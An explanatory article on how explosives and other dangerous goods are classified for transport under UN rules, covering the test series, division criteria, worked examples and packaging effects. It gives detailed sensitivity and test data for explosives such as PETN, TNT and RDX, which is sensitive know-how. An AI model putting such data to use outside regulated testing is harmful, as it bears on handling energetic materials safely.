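# Test-based hazard classification of explosives and other dangerous goods

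## What dangerous goods classes are and who writes the rules

Dangerous goods are substances and articles that can burn, explode, poison, corrode or do other harm during transport. Examples include petrol, chlorine, fireworks, clinical waste and laptop batteries. Someone must assign each product to a class before it is transported, because the class determines its packaging, its warning label and what else can travel in the same truck. Much of this classification relies on standardized tests, in which a laboratory heats, strikes or burns a sample in a set way and uses the result to determine the product's class.

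The consignor, the company that offers the goods for transport, usually classifies them. For some goods, especially explosives, a national body called the competent authority must make or approve the classification.

### Nine classes

Most countries follow a scheme that comes from the United Nations. The UN's *Recommendations on the Transport of Dangerous Goods* (2019) divide dangerous goods into nine classes by their main hazard and split some classes into divisions.

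| Class | What it covers | Divisions | Familiar example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explosives | 1.1 to 1.6 | Fireworks |
| 2 | Gases | 2.1 flammable; 2.2 non-flammable and non-toxic; 2.3 toxic | Propane (2.1) |
| 3 | Flammable liquids | None | Acetone |
| 4 | Flammable solids and related substances | 4.1 flammable solids, self-reactive and polymerizing substances, solid desensitized explosives; 4.2 liable to spontaneous combustion; 4.3 emit flammable gas on contact with water | Safety matches (4.1) |
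| 5 | Oxidizing substances and organic peroxides | 5.1 oxidizing substances; 5.2 organic peroxides | Ammonium nitrate (5.1) |
| 6 | Toxic and infectious substances | 6.1 toxic; 6.2 infectious | Cyanide salts (6.1) |
| 7 | Radioactive material | None | Medical isotopes |
| 8 | Corrosive substances | None | Car battery acid |
| 9 | Miscellaneous, including environmentally hazardous substances | None | Lithium batteries |

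An oxidizing substance helps other materials burn, generally by giving off oxygen, and may not be combustible itself. A desensitized explosive is one that the manufacturer has wetted or diluted until it no longer behaves like an explosive. The order of the class numbers does not reflect the degree of danger.

A class alone doesn't tell a firefighter enough to deal with a leaking drum, so the UN also keeps a Dangerous Goods List, which gives each entry a four-digit UN number and an official shipping name. Some entries cover one well-defined substance, such as acetone (UN 1090), while others cover a family of products, such as adhesives (UN 1133). Catch-all entries are marked "n.o.s.", for "not otherwise specified", and can be narrow (UN 1987, alcohols, n.o.s.) or broad (UN 1993, flammable liquid, n.o.s.). The consignor must use the most specific entry that fits, so a new solvent blend can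 travel as "flammable liquid, n.o.s." only if the list has no better description.

Most substances also get a packing group, which grades their danger within the class as high (I), medium (II) or low (III). The group mainly determines how strong the packaging must be. Explosives, gases, radioactive material, organic peroxides, infectious substances, self-reactive substances and articles (manufactured objects) have no packing groups.

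Many products have more than one hazard. If such a product is not on the list by name, the classifier looks up its pair of hazards in a precedence table. For example, a flammable liquid whose toxicity is in packing group II goes in Class 3 (flammable liquids) if its flammability is also in packing group II, but in Division 6.1 (toxic substances) if its flammability is only in packing group III. The lesser hazard is kept as a "subsidiary hazard". Explosives don't need the table, because Class 1 takes precedence over all other hazards.

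### The six explosives divisions

The United States transport rule, as copied in CustomsMobile's *§ 173.50*, describes an explosion as "an extremely rapid release of gas and heat". The UN defines an explosive substance as a solid or liquid that can, by chemical reaction, produce gas at a temperature, pressure and speed that damage the surroundings. The UN definition also includes pyrotechnic substances, even those that give off no gas.

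The six divisions of Class 1 differ in the kind of harm to expect if something goes wrong. Fireworks provide examples of four of them, because a table in the United Nations text assigns each type of firework to a division.

- **Division 1.1** is for a mass explosion hazard, meaning that almost the entire load explodes at practically the same moment. Report shells, the aerial fireworks that make a bang, belong here whatever their size.
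- **Division 1.2** is for things that throw out fragments or burning pieces but do not mass explode. A Roman candle with an inner diameter of 50 mm or more, and without flash composition (the fast-burning powder that makes the bang), is an example.
- **Division 1.3** is for fire, with at most a minor blast or minor projection. A fountain that holds a kilogram or more of pyrotechnic substance goes here.
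- **Division 1.4** is for a small hazard, where the effects stay largely within the package. Party poppers and most small sparklers are in this division.
- **Division 1.5** is for substances that could mass explode but are so insensitive that they are very unlikely to do so in normal transport. Some of the ammonium nitrate and fuel oil mixtures that quarries use for blasting are the usual example.
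- **Division 1.6** is for extremely insensitive articles in which an accident would set off one article and not its neighbours. There is no household example; the division exists for certain military munitions.

Divisions 1.1 to 1.4 in this list run roughly from worst to mildest, but Division 1.5 doesn't continue that order. A truckload of Division 1.5 blasting agent can do as much damage as a truckload of Division 1.1 explosive, though it is harder to set off.

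The letter after the division is the compatibility group, which identifies the kinds of explosives that may travel together. The thirteen letters are A to H, J, K, L, N and S. Group B includes detonators for blasting, and group D includes ordinary high explosives without any means of initiation, so a loader can quickly tell from the letters to keep the two apart. Group L is for explosives with some special hazard, such as a reaction with water, and each type in it needs to be isolated from the others. The division and letter together form the classification code, such as 1.1D or 1.4S. The UN scheme uses only 35 of the 78 possible combinations of six divisions and thirteen letters.

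Most of the letters depend on what the product contains and how the manufacturer built it. Group S instead covers items whose effects stay inside the package if they go off by accident, which a classifier normally has to show by testing.

### Hazard and risk

The divisions describe hazard, which in this field means the harm a substance or object can do. Risk is the likelihood that it will do that harm in use, given the quantity, who is near it and what precautions they take. A sealed bottle of strong acid in a locked cupboard has the same hazard as an open beaker of it on a kitchen table, but a much lower risk.

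Classification deals almost entirely with hazard. UNITAR's *Understanding the Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2024) reports that the GHS negotiators agreed early on to base classes on a chemical's intrinsic properties. Once a consumer product has been classified, a national authority may consider how likely harm is before deciding what the label must tell the buyer. The United Nations' *Amendments to the seventh revised edition of the Globally Harmonized System* (2019) likewise added that the system offers advice on managing risk only occasionally and as guidance.

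Dangerous goods classes are based on what a chemical does because a manufacturer can find that out, but can't know who will handle the drum five owners later. As a result, readers can learn little from a class alone about how worried to be.

The separation is also imperfect. Division 1.5 differs from Division 1.1 in the probability that the load will go off, so the hazard classes themselves include a judgement about likelihood. Test results also depend on more than chemistry, and for explosives the packaging is often decisive. The United Nations' *Manual of Tests and Criteria* (2019) acknowledges that density, particle size and humidity can affect an outcome, as can quantity and packaging for some hazards.

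### Three UN texts

Most of what follows from a classification goes back to one of three documents.

The Model Regulations, an annex to the Recommendations, set out the nine classes, the Dangerous Goods List, and the rules on packing, labels and transport documents. They do not bind anyone until governments and the bodies responsible for air, sea, road and rail transport adopt them. The drafters still wrote "shall" instead of "should" throughout so that legislators could copy the text directly.

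The Manual of Tests and Criteria (the Manual) describes the tests and the results that count as a pass or a fail. Its first part covers explosives, and later parts cover other subjects, including self-reactive substances, flammability, oxidizers and batteries. The Manual warns that it is not a set of procedures that "will unerringly lead to a proper classification", and it allows competent authorities, where appropriate, to skip a test, vary its details or ask for additional tests.

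The third text is the Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS), which people in the trade call the Purple Book. It extends classification beyond transport to workplaces, storage and supply, and prescribes the labels and safety data sheets for each hazard. According to UNITAR, before the GHS existed, a product could count as flammable or toxic in one country but not in another. The GHS is not binding either, and countries choose which parts of it to adopt.

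The other two both rely on the Manual's tests for physical hazards such as explosion and fire. Earlier editions of the Manual referred to products "as packaged for transport", which does not fit a chemical in a factory vat, so the 2019 edition says "as offered for classification" where the tests apply beyond transport. The committee also removed the reference to transport from the Manual's title.

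The GHS and the transport rules share tests, but their hazard classes do not match. The Manual includes a table comparing the two sets of classes, and a few of its rows show the differences.

| GHS hazard class | Transport class |
|---|---|
| Flammable liquids, Categories 1 to 3 | Class 3 |
| Desensitized explosives | Class 3 if liquid, Division 4.1 if solid |
| Acute toxicity, Categories 1 to 3 | Division 6.1 if solid or liquid, Division 2.3 if a gas |
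| Corrosive to metals | Class 8 |
| Skin corrosion, Category 1 | Class 8 |
| Harm to aquatic life (categories Acute 1, Chronic 1 and Chronic 2) | Class 9 |

GHS classes and transport classes do not always match one to one. Desensitized explosives fall into two transport classes, while the two kinds of corrosion are separate GHS classes that share one transport class. Transport Class 4 alone corresponds to seven GHS classes. Some hazards are covered by only one of the systems. Radioactive material has a transport class but no GHS class. The GHS also covers long-term health hazards such as cancer, which the transport classes leave out because they deal with hazards during the journey. A chemical in acute toxicity Category 4 gets a warning label in the workplace but is not included in Division 6.1.

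Even the closest match in the 2019 table, the one-for-one row for the six explosives divisions, is out of date because the 2021 edition of the GHS moved explosives into categories specific to the GHS. The United Nations describes the table as indicative and advises against relying on it alone to translate one classification into the other. In practice, a company has to classify the same drum separately under each system.

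### Who writes them

One committee under the UN Economic and Social Council now maintains all three texts. It began as the Committee of Experts on the Transport of Dangerous Goods and published its first recommendations in 1956. A Council resolution of April 1957 provided for their regular revision. The first version of the Manual followed in 1984. In December 1996 the committee recast its recommendations as Model Regulations, hoping that governments and transport bodies would adopt them in full.

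The GHS began with the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, which called for a harmonized system of chemical classification and labelling, "if feasible, by the year 2000". The transport committee and the International Labour Organization (ILO) led the work on physical hazards. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development handled health and environmental hazards, and the ILO handled labels and data sheets. In a resolution of 26 October 1999, the Council widened the transport committee's mandate to cover the new system. The enlarged committee replaced the old one in 2001, with one sub-committee for transport and another for the GHS. The GHS sub-committee adopted the system in December 2002.

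The committee works in two-year cycles, with the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) in Geneva as its secretariat. A draft resolution in the United Nations' *Work of the Committee of Experts on the Transport of Dangerous Goods* (2025) describes participation by experts from developing countries and countries with economies in transition as "relatively poor".

Because of the two-year cycle, anyone who relies on a classification has to check which edition it comes from. The current Model Regulations are the twenty-fourth revised edition, from 2025. The committee adopted the changes for it on 6 December 2024, and a UN notice lists the main ones, reproduced on the website of IHMM (2025), an American institute for hazardous materials managers. The listed changes cover hybrid batteries and samples of energetic materials, among other things, and none affects the nine classes or the six divisions.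 The current Manual is the eighth revised edition together with Amendment 1, which UNECE's *Amendments to part I* (2025) dates to October 2025.

The current edition of the GHS is the eleventh. It appeared on the UNECE website on 12 September 2025, according to *Breaking! The 11th Revised Edition of the UN GHS Officially Released* by CIRS Group, a chemical compliance consultancy. The twelfth edition was still a draft in July 2026, according to CIRS Group.

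### Three routes to a class

A product can reach its class by test, by calculation or by default assignment.

In classification by testing, a laboratory runs the tests in the Manual on the substance itself or on the package as it will travel, and the classifier compares the results with the criteria. For explosives, the United Nations text also allows accident data to count, so the classification does not always depend on test results alone.

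Classifiers use calculation for mixtures, to avoid running a new animal study for every brand of drain cleaner. They combine existing data on the ingredients by formula, or check whether a harmful ingredient exceeds a cut-off concentration. The methods in UNITAR's summary table all concern health and environmental hazards, so a manufacturer could not use them to determine whether a mixture explodes.

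Default assignment gives a product its class by rule, without a test of the item itself. With the competent authority's agreement, an importer can use the firework table to find a firework's division from its type, size and composition. The stated reasons for this are that there are a great many kinds of firework and perhaps too few places to test them. A default can even override a test. A "waterfall", the firework that produces a curtain of sparks, goes in Division 1.1 if it contains flash composition, even if it behaves mildly in laboratory tests.

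Calculation and default assignment still depend on earlier tests. The toxicity figures for ingredients came largely from animal studies, and the UN asks for full test data before it adds a new type of firework to the table. If those results were wrong, or came from products unlike the one being classified, the error carries over into classifications that no laboratory has checked.

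## Testing a substance for the explosives class and assigning a division

A company with a chemical that might explode has to classify it in two stages under the United Nations Manual. In the acceptance stage, the classifier uses test series 1 to 4 to decide whether the product is explosive enough for Class 1 and stable enough to transport. In the assignment stage, the classifier uses series 5 to 7 to determine its division within the class. Each series is a group of tests used to answer one question in a flow chart.

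| Series | Question | What a "+" leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the substance have explosive properties? | Series 2 |
| 2 | Is it too insensitive for the class? | It remains a candidate for Class 1 |
| 3 | Is the substance too sensitive or unstable? | It cannot travel in that form |
| 4 | Is the article or package too dangerous to carry? | It cannot travel in that form |
| 5 | Is the substance insensitive enough for Division 1.5? | Not Division 1.5 |
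| 6 | Which of Divisions 1.1 to 1.4 fits? | No "+" or "−"; the observed effects decide |
| 7 | Is the article insensitive enough for Division 1.6? | Not Division 1.6 |

A "+" means that the sample reacted in the way the laboratory was testing for. An eighth series applies only to ammonium nitrate emulsions, suspensions and gels. The criteria and figures that follow come from the 2019 edition of the Manual, the one before the current edition.

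EU law uses the same tests but divides the procedure into three steps, because it treats series 1 as a separate step. The legal text, as copied in REACH Online's *Additional Classification Considerations*, calls the procedure "very complex".

### Screening on paper

Before anyone sets up a test, a chemist can rule out many substances on paper. Explosive behaviour comes from certain groups of atoms that can react and cause a very rapid rise in temperature or pressure. Under the EU text, a substance with none of these groups is not an explosive. If the groups contain oxygen, the chemist calculates the oxygen balance, which is the oxygen that the molecule lacks for complete combustion, as a percentage of its weight. For a molecule with x carbon, y hydrogen and z oxygen atoms, the formula is:

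Oxygen balance = −1600 × (2x + y/2 − z) / molecular weight

An oxygen balance below −200 also keeps the substance out of the explosives class. Musk xylene, a synthetic fragrance ingredient and a close chemical relative of TNT, has the formula C12H15N3O6 and a molecular weight of about 297. Its oxygen balance is −1600 × 25.5 / 297, or about −137, so this calculation does not exclude it from the class.

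Two more criteria can rule out the explosives class before testing. An organic substance is not an explosive if its decomposition starts below 500 °C and releases less than 500 joules per gram. A mixture of an inorganic oxidizer with organic material is not an explosive if it contains less than 15% of a stronger oxidizer (GHS Categories 1 and 2) or less than 30% of a weaker one (Category 3). A mixture that contains a known explosive must always go through the acceptance tests.

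### Series 1 and 2: the same equipment with different cut-offs

Series 1 has three types of test: for shock, for heating in a confined space and for ignition in a confined space. A "+" result in any one test is enough to show explosive properties.

The shock test is the UN gap test, which checks whether a detonation can travel through the substance. A detonation is an explosive reaction that moves through a material faster than sound does, while a deflagration is slower and spreads by burning. The technician fills a steel tube 40 cm long and 48 mm across, with walls 4 mm thick and a plastic sheet over the bottom. If the sample is solid, the technician taps the tube until the contents stop settling. The tube stands upright on a booster, a 160 g charge of high explosive, with a detonator fixed against it. A steel witness plate, 15 cm square and 3 mm thick, sits just above the top of the tube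 to show whether the detonation reaches that end.

The technician then fires the booster and inspects the remains. The result is "+" if the tube has broken up along its whole length or the plate has a hole through it. Otherwise, it is "−". The laboratory runs a second trial unless the first shows a detonation, and the more severe result counts.

The booster alone can partly break a tube full of water and make the plate bulge, and this counts as a "−". The Manual's sample results for PETN, a powerful high explosive, fall on both sides of the cut-off. A mixture of one part PETN to four parts lactose broke all 40 cm of the tube and made a hole in the plate. With one part PETN to nine parts lactose, only 17 cm of the tube broke and the plate was undamaged, so the result was "−".

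In series 2, the laboratory repeats the gap test with a 50 mm block of acrylic as the gap between the booster and the sample. Series 1 has no gap. The block weakens the shock, so only more sensitive substances detonate. Nitromethane, a flammable liquid, punches a hole in the plate in series 1 but doesn't damage it in series 2.

The result depends on a substance's density as well as its chemistry. Flaked TNT, at 710 kg per cubic metre, is "+" with or without the acrylic block. Cast TNT, at about twice that density, is "+" without the block and "−" with it. The laboratory therefore has to record the density of every sample. If a liquid might be transported in a tank or a container of more than 450 litres, the laboratory also runs the series 1 gap test with bubbles in the liquid.

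In the heating test, called the Koenen test, the technician packs the substance into a thin steel tube 75 mm long, leaves 15 mm free at the top, and closes the tube with a plate that has a round hole in it. Four gas burners heat the tube by about 3.3 °C per second inside a protective box. As the substance decomposes, gas escapes through the hole. If gas forms faster than it can escape, the pressure rises until the tube bursts, at roughly 290 times atmospheric pressure. The technician collects the pieces and grades the damage with a letter.

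| Effect | State of the tube | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| O | Unchanged | No explosion |
| A | Bottom bulged | No explosion |
| B | Bottom and wall bulged | No explosion |
| C | Bottom split | No explosion |
| D | Wall split | No explosion |
| E | In two pieces | No explosion |
| F | In three or more mainly large pieces | Explosion |
| G | In many mainly small pieces, closing device intact | Explosion |
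| H | In many very small pieces, closing device bulged or broken | Explosion |

The result is "explosion" if the steel tube breaks into three or more pieces, and "no explosion" otherwise. The part of the tube that stays in the closing device counts as one piece.

The test requires heating several tubes. The laboratory starts with a hole 20 mm wide and, if nothing explodes, tries narrower holes down to 1 mm until a tube does. It then tries progressively wider holes until three trials at the same size all end without an explosion. The limiting diameter is the widest hole at which a tube exploded. A large limiting diameter indicates a violent substance, because the gas burst the tube despite the wide opening.

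A limiting diameter of 1 mm or more is "+" in series 1, and 2 mm or more is "+" in series 2. The laboratory can use the same measurement for both series, so it doesn't need to heat more tubes for series 2. Guanidine nitrate, with a limiting diameter of 1.5 mm, is "+" in series 1 and "−" in series 2.

In the ignition test, the laboratory ignites 5 g of the substance in a small steel vessel and records the pressure. In series 1, the result is "+" if the pressure reaches 2,070 kilopascals above atmospheric pressure. In series 2, the pressure must also rise from 690 to 2,070 kilopascals in less than 30 milliseconds. The laboratory runs three trials and uses the fastest. Guanidine nitrate took 606 milliseconds, so its result again changed from "+" in series 1 to "−" in series 2. A sample that fails to ignite also gets a "−", although the Manual warns that the substance may still have explosive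 properties.

If all three series 2 results are "−", the substance is too insensitive for the class and leaves it. One "+" keeps it in.

Because gap tests are costly, laboratories can sometimes avoid them. Under the EU text, an organic material that releases less than 800 joules per gram when it decomposes does not need either gap test. Above that figure, the laboratory can first run one of three tests of explosive power. If that test shows no power, the gap test result is "−" by default. If it shows even low power, the result is "+" by default, and only the gap test can change it to "−".

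### Series 3 and 4: stability and sensitivity

Test series 1 and 2 deal with substances that may be too mild for Class 1. Series 3 and 4 identify substances too dangerous to transport.

Series 3 has four types of test, all on small samples:

- **Impact.** In the recommended test, the BAM Fallhammer, a weight falls on 40 cubic millimetres of the substance. The result is "+" if at least one of six trials at 2 joules or less causes an explosion. A 1 kg weight falling 20 cm delivers about 2 joules.
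- **Friction.** A machine drags a porcelain plate under a loaded porcelain peg, with the sample in between. An explosion in any of six trials at a load below 80 newtons is "+".
- **Heat.** The sample spends 48 hours at 75 °C. It gets a "+" if it ignites, explodes or heats itself by 3 °C or more.
- **Fire.** The laboratory burns two 10 g samples and two 100 g samples, usually on sawdust soaked in kerosene. Any explosion is "+".

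A substance that gets a "+" in the heat test cannot be transported unless the manufacturer changes it and it passes a new test. After a "+" for impact, friction or fire, the manufacturer can encapsulate or package the substance and try again in series 4. Wetting also helps. Dry PETN explodes at a friction load of 60 newtons, which is a "+", while PETN with 25% water does not explode until the load reaches 160 newtons. The laboratory must use the least wetting agent the specification allows, so that a manufacturer cannot test a wetter sample than it ships.

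Laboratories can use one of six alternatives to the BAM Fallhammer, and their choice can determine whether a borderline explosive counts as unstable. Dry RDX, a military high explosive, has a limiting energy of 5 joules on the Fallhammer, so it passes. The British Rotter test uses RDX as its reference standard and gives a "+" to any solid at least as sensitive, so dry RDX fails. The United Nations aims to have only one test, or combination of tests, for each property, but in 2019 it still accepted the alternatives.

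Series 4 covers articles, packaged articles and packaged substances. Articles go through the same 48 hours at 75 °C, and fail if they explode, ignite, warm up by more than 3 °C, damage their casing or leak explosive. In the second test, three packages or articles are each dropped once from 12 metres onto a steel plate set on concrete, and a fire or explosion counts as a failure ("+"). A package that only breaks open does not fail, because the test assesses the explosive, not the packaging. In the Manual's examples, dynamite passed all three drops, but a projectile component with a detonator and fuze ignited on the first.

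For liquids, the laboratory drops a filled steel tube from up to 5 metres. Nitroglycerine detonated from less than 25 cm.

The competent authority can waive some or all of series 4 if there is enough information to show that an article is safe to carry. It can also ask for more tests if it suspects that the journey will expose the product to conditions the tests don't cover.

### The order of testing

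Classifiers judge the results in the order of the series numbers, but laboratories run Series 3 first to protect their staff. Starting with Series 1 would mean firing 160 g of high explosive under half a litre of an unfamiliar substance, whereas Series 3 starts with samples thousands of times smaller.

If a new substance was not designed to explode, the laboratory can skip series 1 and go straight to series 2. Series 2 uses the same equipment but has a stricter criterion for a "+", so a substance that gets a "+" there would also have got one in series 1. A substance that gets three "−" results in series 2 is excluded from the explosives class, regardless of what series 1 would have shown. Running series 1 can still save money later, because a "−" in its gap test allows the laboratory to skip one of the full-package tests in series 6.

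A substance designed to explode starts with series 3, skipping series 1 and 2. If it passes, it goes straight to division assignment.

### Division 1.1 without a test

The flow chart for divisions applies to every accepted product except those that the classifier declares to be in Division 1.1 from the outset. Series 6 tests could only confirm that division or move the product to a less hazardous one, so skipping them is unlikely to hide a worse hazard. The manufacturer saves the cost of testing its packages but must follow the rules for a mass explosion hazard, even if the packages would only burn.

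The declaration covers only the division. The product must still undergo test series 3 or 4, because an explosive that goes off when dropped is unfit for transport in any division.

### Series 5 and 7: very insensitive explosives

To be assigned to Division 1.5, a substance must pass all three types of test in series 5, and a "+" in any of them rules it out. In the first, the laboratory fires a standard detonator in a cardboard tube of the substance standing over a steel plate 1 mm thick. The result is "+" if the plate tears so that light shows through, but not if it only bulges or cracks. The second checks whether burning can turn into detonation. The laboratory lights 5 g of black powder in the middle of a steel pipe filled with the substance, and a hole in the plate welded to the pipe's end counts as "+". In the third, the laboratory heats at least 150 litres of the packaged substance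 over a large fire, and an explosion counts as "+".

Division 1.6 needs the most testing, with eleven types of test in series 7. Six test the explosive substance alone, using shocks, impacts, fire and slow heating to 365 °C. The other five test the finished article and include exposure to fire, slow heating, bullets and fragments, and a test in which the laboratory detonates one article to see whether its neighbour also detonates.

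The amount of testing a substance needs depends on its role in the article. A main explosive charge must pass all six substance tests. A booster that is wider than 50 mm, or larger than 5% of the main charge by volume, must pass two of them. A small explosive device that moves or cuts something inside the article needs none if it cannot set off the main charge. The Manual requires the classifier to be able to justify internationally any variation in test series 5, 6 or 7.

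### Series 6: one package, a stack and a bonfire

Test series 6 determines the division of most explosives. The laboratory tests complete packages as they will be transported, and has to arrange them realistically and in the way that will produce the most severe result.

In test 6(a), the laboratory sets off a single package from the inside. The package stands on a steel witness plate, with containers of sand or earth at least half a metre thick on top of it and on every side. The laboratory uses a detonator for a substance meant to detonate and an igniter with at most 30 g of black powder for one meant to burn. For a substance not meant to explode, it uses a detonator first and, if the substance doesn't explode, an igniter. A crater, a damaged plate, a measurable blast or scattered sand points to a mass explosion and makes the product a candidate for Division 1.1. The laboratory runs three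 trials unless an earlier one is decisive.

Test 6(b) uses a stack of packages totalling at least 150 litres, surrounded by a metre of sand or earth. The laboratory sets off one package near the middle. If more than one package explodes practically at once, the product goes in Division 1.1. The evidence is the same as in 6(a), except that the crater, plate damage and blast must be clearly greater than a single package would cause.

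In test 6(c), the bonfire test, the packages sit on a metal grid over a fire of about 800 °C that burns for at least 30 minutes. Three aluminium screens, each 2 metres square and 2 mm thick, stand 4 metres away. The classifier works down the list below and stops at the first entry that applies.

| Result | Any one of these is enough |
|---|---|
| Division 1.1 | A mass explosion, in which so much of the load explodes that a classifier should assume it all goes at once |
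| Division 1.2 | A hole in any screen; a metal fragment with more than 20 joules of energy |
| Division 1.3 | A fireball or jet of flame that reaches beyond a screen; a burning fragment thrown more than 15 m; a burning time under 35 seconds per 100 kg of explosive |
| Division 1.4, not group S | A fireball or jet of flame that reaches more than 1 m beyond the fire; a burning fragment thrown more than 5 m; a dent of more than 4 mm in a screen; a metal fragment with more than 8 joules; a burning time under 330 seconds per 100 kg |
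| Division 1.4, group S | None of the above, though some articles also need test 6(d), on an unconfined package |

If there are no hazardous effects at all, the product may be able to leave Class 1.

The technician weighs each fragment, measures how far it travelled and reads its energy from a chart, rather than measuring the energy in flight. A metal fragment reaches the 20 joule limit if it weighs 25 g and travels 83.6 metres, or weighs 500 g and travels 8.9 metres. The chart works only for metal, so the classifier has to judge other fragments separately.

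The burning times correspond to levels of heat, which the Manual calculates as F = CE / (4πR²t), where F is the average heat reaching a point, E is the explosive's total energy, R is the distance, t is the burning time and C is a constant, 0.33. The Manual assumes that the explosive releases 12,500 joules per gram, so 100 kg contains 1.25 billion joules. If that burns in 35 seconds, a point 15 metres away receives about 4 kilowatts per square metre. The 330 second limit corresponds to the same heat at 5 metres. A classifier can adjust the times for explosives that release more or less energy. For articles and low-energy substances, the laboratory can measure the heat directly instead of using the 35 second limit.

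Laboratories normally run the bonfire test only once, so a single fire can decide the division. They repeat it if the fuel runs out and leaves a significant amount of explosive unburned, or if the result is unclear. *Explosives*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, recommends wood as the fuel because it is the cheapest option and because diesel makes black smoke that hides the test from the cameras. It also warns that a wind above 6 metres per second may carry away so much heat that some items never go off. The company then has to destroy those items where they lie, because their condition is unknown.

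The guidance suggests marking arrows on the boxes so that the contents point towards the screens, and filming with two colour cameras. A company that is sure its product will not produce fragments may be able to do without screens, but it should ask HSE before the test. The company must also keep its own records, because HSE does not, and the regulator may ask for them at any point in the product's life. Anyone who takes the test items to the site by road in Great Britain must first apply to HSE for a "Samples Explosives" classification.

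Not every product needs all three tests. The main exceptions are:

- The laboratory can skip 6(a) if a package holds only one article, or if the articles travel without packaging.
- It can skip 6(b) if the explosion in 6(a) left the outside of the package undamaged or was too feeble to spread.
- It can skip 6(c) if practically the whole stack exploded at once in 6(b), because the product is then already in Division 1.1.
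- It can skip the whole series if other results or available information point unambiguously to one division.

### Hexanitrostilbene and musk xylene

The United Nations Manual includes two worked examples. The first is hexanitrostilbene, a yellow-orange powder. Because it is manufactured as an explosive, it skips test series 1 and 2 and starts with series 3.

A 100 g sample of hexanitrostilbene stayed stable for 48 hours at 75 °C. Its limiting impact energy was 5 joules, above the 2 joule cut-off, and its limiting friction load was above 240 newtons, against a cut-off of 80 newtons. In the fire test, the powder ignited and burned without exploding. All four results were "−", so the substance was stable enough for provisional acceptance into the class.

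Hexanitrostilbene was not a candidate for Division 1.5, so it went to test series 6. The laboratory set off a detonator in a 50 kg fibreboard drum, which detonated and left a crater, and then tested three drums together with the same result. This put the substance in Division 1.1 without the need for a bonfire test, though the manufacturer could have accepted that division after the first drum.

Musk xylene needed more tests because it is not manufactured as an explosive. In the series 1 gap test, all 40 cm of the tube broke, so the result was "+". In the Koenen test, 22.6 g of the powder reacted after 52 seconds and broke the tube into large pieces, effect F. The limiting diameter was 5 mm, so this result was also "+". The powder did not ignite in the time/pressure test, which gave a "−". The two "+" results showed that musk xylene has explosive properties, although one would have been enough.

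In series 2, the acrylic block stopped the detonation and the gap test result changed to "−". The time/pressure test was again "−". The Koenen result of 5 mm was still far above the new cut-off of 2 mm, and this single "+" kept musk xylene in the class. In the Koenen test, musk xylene is as violent as a mixture of 95% PETN and 5% wax, which also has a limiting diameter of 5 mm.

The Series 3 tests showed that the substance is hard to set off. It took 25 joules of impact to make it explode, five times as much as hexanitrostilbene requires, and the limiting friction load was above 360 newtons. It was stable at 75 °C and burned slowly. The classifier provisionally accepted it into the class of explosives.

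The full packages behaved very differently from the steel tubes. A detonator in a 50 kg drum caused only some decomposition around the detonator, and an igniter caused no more than that. The laboratory could have skipped the igniter test, because musk xylene had already got a "−" in the series 2 ignition test. Since there was no effect outside the drum, the stack test was unnecessary. The laboratory then put three 50 kg drums over a wood fire, where they burned slowly with black smoke.

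The classifier then worked through the remaining questions and found no mass explosion, dangerous projection, violent burning or anything that would hinder firefighters nearby. The last question was whether the manufacturer had made musk xylene for an explosive or pyrotechnic effect. It had not, so the classifier excluded the substance from Class 1 and had to consider it for other classes.

### The maker's purpose

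The question about purpose appears twice in the flow charts. A substance skips series 1 and 2 if the answer at the start is "yes". It can leave the class at the end if it has shown no hazardous effects in series 6 and the answer is "no". Purpose also affects whether test 6(a) uses a detonator or an igniter.

A product's intended use can affect its classification, which is strange in a system that mostly classifies products by what they can do. Suppose two factories make identical drums of musk xylene, one for perfume and one as an explosive. Both drums would burn slowly in the bonfire test, but the perfume ingredient would leave Class 1, while the explosive would stay in it, probably as 1.4S, and need different paperwork.

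The procedure begins with a question about the manufacturer's purpose because some explosives are deliberately made hard to set off, and series 2 might exclude them from the class. Cast TNT, for example, got a "−" in the series 2 gap test, and its exclusion should not depend on two more tests. If a product was made to explode, that is evidence that it can do so under some conditions, even if the laboratory hasn't reproduced them.

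There is less reason to ask about purpose at the end. By then the laboratory has tested the actual packages, and knowing the product's purpose adds little to what the bonfire test has shown about transport. One could argue that a product sold as an explosive is more likely to end up near detonators and other explosives, but that concerns risk, which the classes mostly leave out.

Purpose matters less for articles, since a device made for an explosive effect can still leave Class 1 if it produces no projection, fire, smoke, heat or loud noise outside itself. The laboratory usually checks this by setting off the device without its package. If the device has some external effect but the packages show no hazard in the bonfire test, the device stays in Division 1.4S.

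A product's purpose is also harder to check than a test result such as a hole in a steel plate. In the musk xylene example, the test entries give sample conditions and observations, but the entry for purpose is just "No". Manufacturers have an incentive to answer "No" because a product is easier to ship outside Class 1.

A company would gain little by lying about a substance's purpose at the final question, because the packages must already have shown no hazardous effects in series 6. The first question is easier to exploit. If a company hid the purpose of a very insensitive explosive, the substance could get three "−" results in series 2 and be excluded from the class before anyone tested a full drum in a fire.

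## How packaging changes an explosive's classification

An explosive is assigned to a division in a particular package, so the same article can belong in Division 1.1 in one box and Division 1.4 in another. Containers can change how a substance behaves. Musk xylene burst a steel tube but burned slowly in a fibreboard drum, and explosives made for blasting and oil drilling also behave differently in different containers.

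According to the United Nations Manual, transport divisions often apply only to "a defined configuration", which means a specific quantity in specific packaging. Under the Manual, a new package design counts as a new product, even if only the inner packaging has changed, because a fairly minor change can turn a lesser hazard into a mass explosion hazard. A manufacturer that replaces cardboard dividers with plastic bags may therefore have to classify an unchanged detonator again.

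In Britain, HSE's *UN test results* recommends testing explosives whose packaging is novel or differs from what the laboratory originally tested. Applicants should also send HSE evidence of how they packed the boxes (drawings, photographs or video), which should match the packaging specification they quote.

### One detonator, three UN numbers

An electric detonator is a small tube of sensitive explosive that fires when a current passes through its wires. The Dangerous Goods List has three entries called "detonators, electric for blasting", and the right one depends on how the packed detonators behave. The choice matters a great deal for air transport, as shown by the limits in a table from ICAO, the UN agency for civil aviation.

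| UN number | Classification code | Passenger aircraft | Cargo aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0030 | 1.1B | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 0255 | 1.4B | Forbidden | Up to 75 kg per package |
| 0456 | 1.4S | Up to 25 kg per package | Up to 100 kg per package |

If detonators lie against each other in a box, one may set off all the rest, which would put the box in 1.1B. Packaging that keeps them apart can limit an accident to one detonator. The box then qualifies for 1.4B if the effects outside it are small, or for 1.4S if the hazardous effects stay inside.

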